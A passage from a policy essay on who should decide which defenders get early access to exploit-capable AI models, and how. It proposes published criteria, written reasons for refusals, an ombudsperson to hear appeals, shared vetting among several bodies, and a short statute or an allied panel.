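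| Better judgment (Raz) | About the model | About hidden foreign ties | About who belongs to the sector | About incidents and repairs |
| Openness to criticism (Buchanan and Keohane) | Partial | Very little | Little beyond the membership | Partial, and less inside an intelligence agency |
| Accountability (Grant and Keohane) | To customers and public opinion | To Congress, courts and voters | To fee-paying members | To a ministry or parent agency |

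Industry bodies and CERTs may look better than they should because they haven't yet had to rank a large number of applicants. The US government has the worst process, but its failings are the easiest to correct because it already answers to legislators and judges and could publish most of a seven-page framework right away. A developer can improve its procedures, as Anthropic did in October, but it can't give the public a vote.

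### Publishing criteria and giving reasons

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organization's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The federation also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It would have federally funded research centers, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, independently assess the evaluation standards.

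These centers don't depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage. But the Defense Department would designate them and already has contracts with them, so they may be less willing to contradict the NSA than the word "independent" implies.

Publishing criteria might help an attacker pose as a defender. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long stated the encryption key lengths and computer performance at which controls apply, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. An access program could similarly publish a requirement that applicants prove authority over their systems, without explaining how investigators detect forged contracts.

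De Mooy also wants a developer to receive written reasons when officials restrict its model, with only narrow redactions for national security. Defenders that are refused access should get the same. This takes little effort if the decider has published its criteria, because it can name the one the applicant failed.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed three things to decide how much process the government owes someone: what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra process would reduce that risk, and how much of a burden that process would put on the government. A hospital refused early access probably has no constitutional right to it, so the case wouldn't bind anyone here, but it is still a sensible guide. A short letter takes little effort and could correct an error about who owns a network, while a full hearing for every applicant would be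 far too burdensome.

### A body to hear appeals

The UN Security Council faced a similar problem when it listed people it linked to al-Qaeda and required governments to freeze their assets. Buchanan and Keohane cite the Council's blacklists as an example of how global rules can hurt individuals. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measures against Yassin Kadi, one of the people listed, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the evidence. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the listing committee unanimously rejects it or refers the case to the full Council.

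An ombudsperson for early access could work in much the same way. She would read classified evidence, hear the applicant, and make a recommendation that stands unless a named official overrules it in writing. Because she would see cases from several developers, she might also notice if small utilities were repeatedly denied access for the same mistaken reason.

Finding an independent reviewer would be difficult, because most people who understand these models have worked for someone with an interest in them. Collin Burns was director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for only four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up equity in the company to take the post. A reviewer therefore needs a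 fixed term, protection from dismissal, and a duty to step aside from cases involving a former employer.

Without waiting for the government, developers could ask the auditors they promised to hire under the White House accord to also review a sample of refusals.

### Dividing the six steps

In one version of this idea, NIST would write the criteria after public comment. CERTs, ISACs and software foundations would nominate organizations that developers had overlooked. A government agency would check for foreign control, and the developer would do the other checks, approve applicants and supervise them. The reviewer would hear appeals.

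If several bodies shared the decision, each would do the work it knows best, and no company or agency could quietly admit a favored organization without help from others. Grant and Keohane caution that this check works only if the participants have different interests, since similar bodies may collude against outsiders. Three security agencies that report to the same president would check one another less than a developer, a civilian standards agency and a hospital association would.

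Bodies that share a decision can blame each other for it, as the developer and the government can now. To prevent that, one named body should issue every decision, and the others should put their advice on record. An applicant could then learn, for example, that the developer had approved its application but the foreign-control check had blocked it, even if the details had to stay secret.

### A statute or an international panel

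The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the rules, and a statute would provide the legal authority that the government's list now lacks. The executive order has already created some of what a law would need, such as the government benchmark for dangerous abilities. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers that benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order.

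Just Security is less hopeful and warns that a compulsory system could entrench the large firms that helped design the voluntary one. Most current proposals concentrate on developers, but Congress could reduce this risk by giving applicants rights too. A short law could name the decider, require published criteria and written reasons, set deadlines, create an appeal, and expire after two years unless renewed. Congress could leave the technical list to an agency that must revise it regularly, as it does with dangerous pathogens.

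An international panel would answer the complaint that Americans decide for everyone. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, since it is an intelligence agency. But a panel that approved individual applicants would be slow, and governments that hack their rivals could use it to learn which organizations were searching for flaws. If every member had a veto, a hostile state could block another country's hospitals from getting early access.

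A panel of allied governments with a narrower job is more plausible. It could comment on criteria, compare how many defenders in each country applied and were accepted, and refer complaints to the appeal body. Washington could still overrule it, so its main power would be to embarrass the US government. That would do more for countries whose opinion Washington values.

### The cost of delay

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that systems stay exposed while people argue about procedure. Attackers were taking over MikroTik routers before a patch existed. A three-month review of every applicant would use up a quarter to half of the expected head start.

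But most of these remedies don't delay anyone who qualifies. Published criteria save time, because applicants know what to send. Only a refused organization waits for an appeal, and it would have been waiting anyway. A ten-day review is short compared with the time most organizations take to install a fix.

Government vetting before approval is more burdensome because every applicant has to wait for it. De Mooy proposes letting a developer release a model once the government's review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. The same default would suit Anthropic's basic tier, where an applicant who had heard nothing after a week could start work while checks continued. This default would be reckless for the tiers that allow users to write exploits, because an attacker could gain access by applying when reviewers were busiest. If reviewers miss the deadline for those tiers,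 the application should go to a more senior official.

Skipping procedure hasn't prevented delay. The Commerce Department issued its June order without a public rule or hearing, and Glasswing's foreign members lost more than two weeks of access because of the order.
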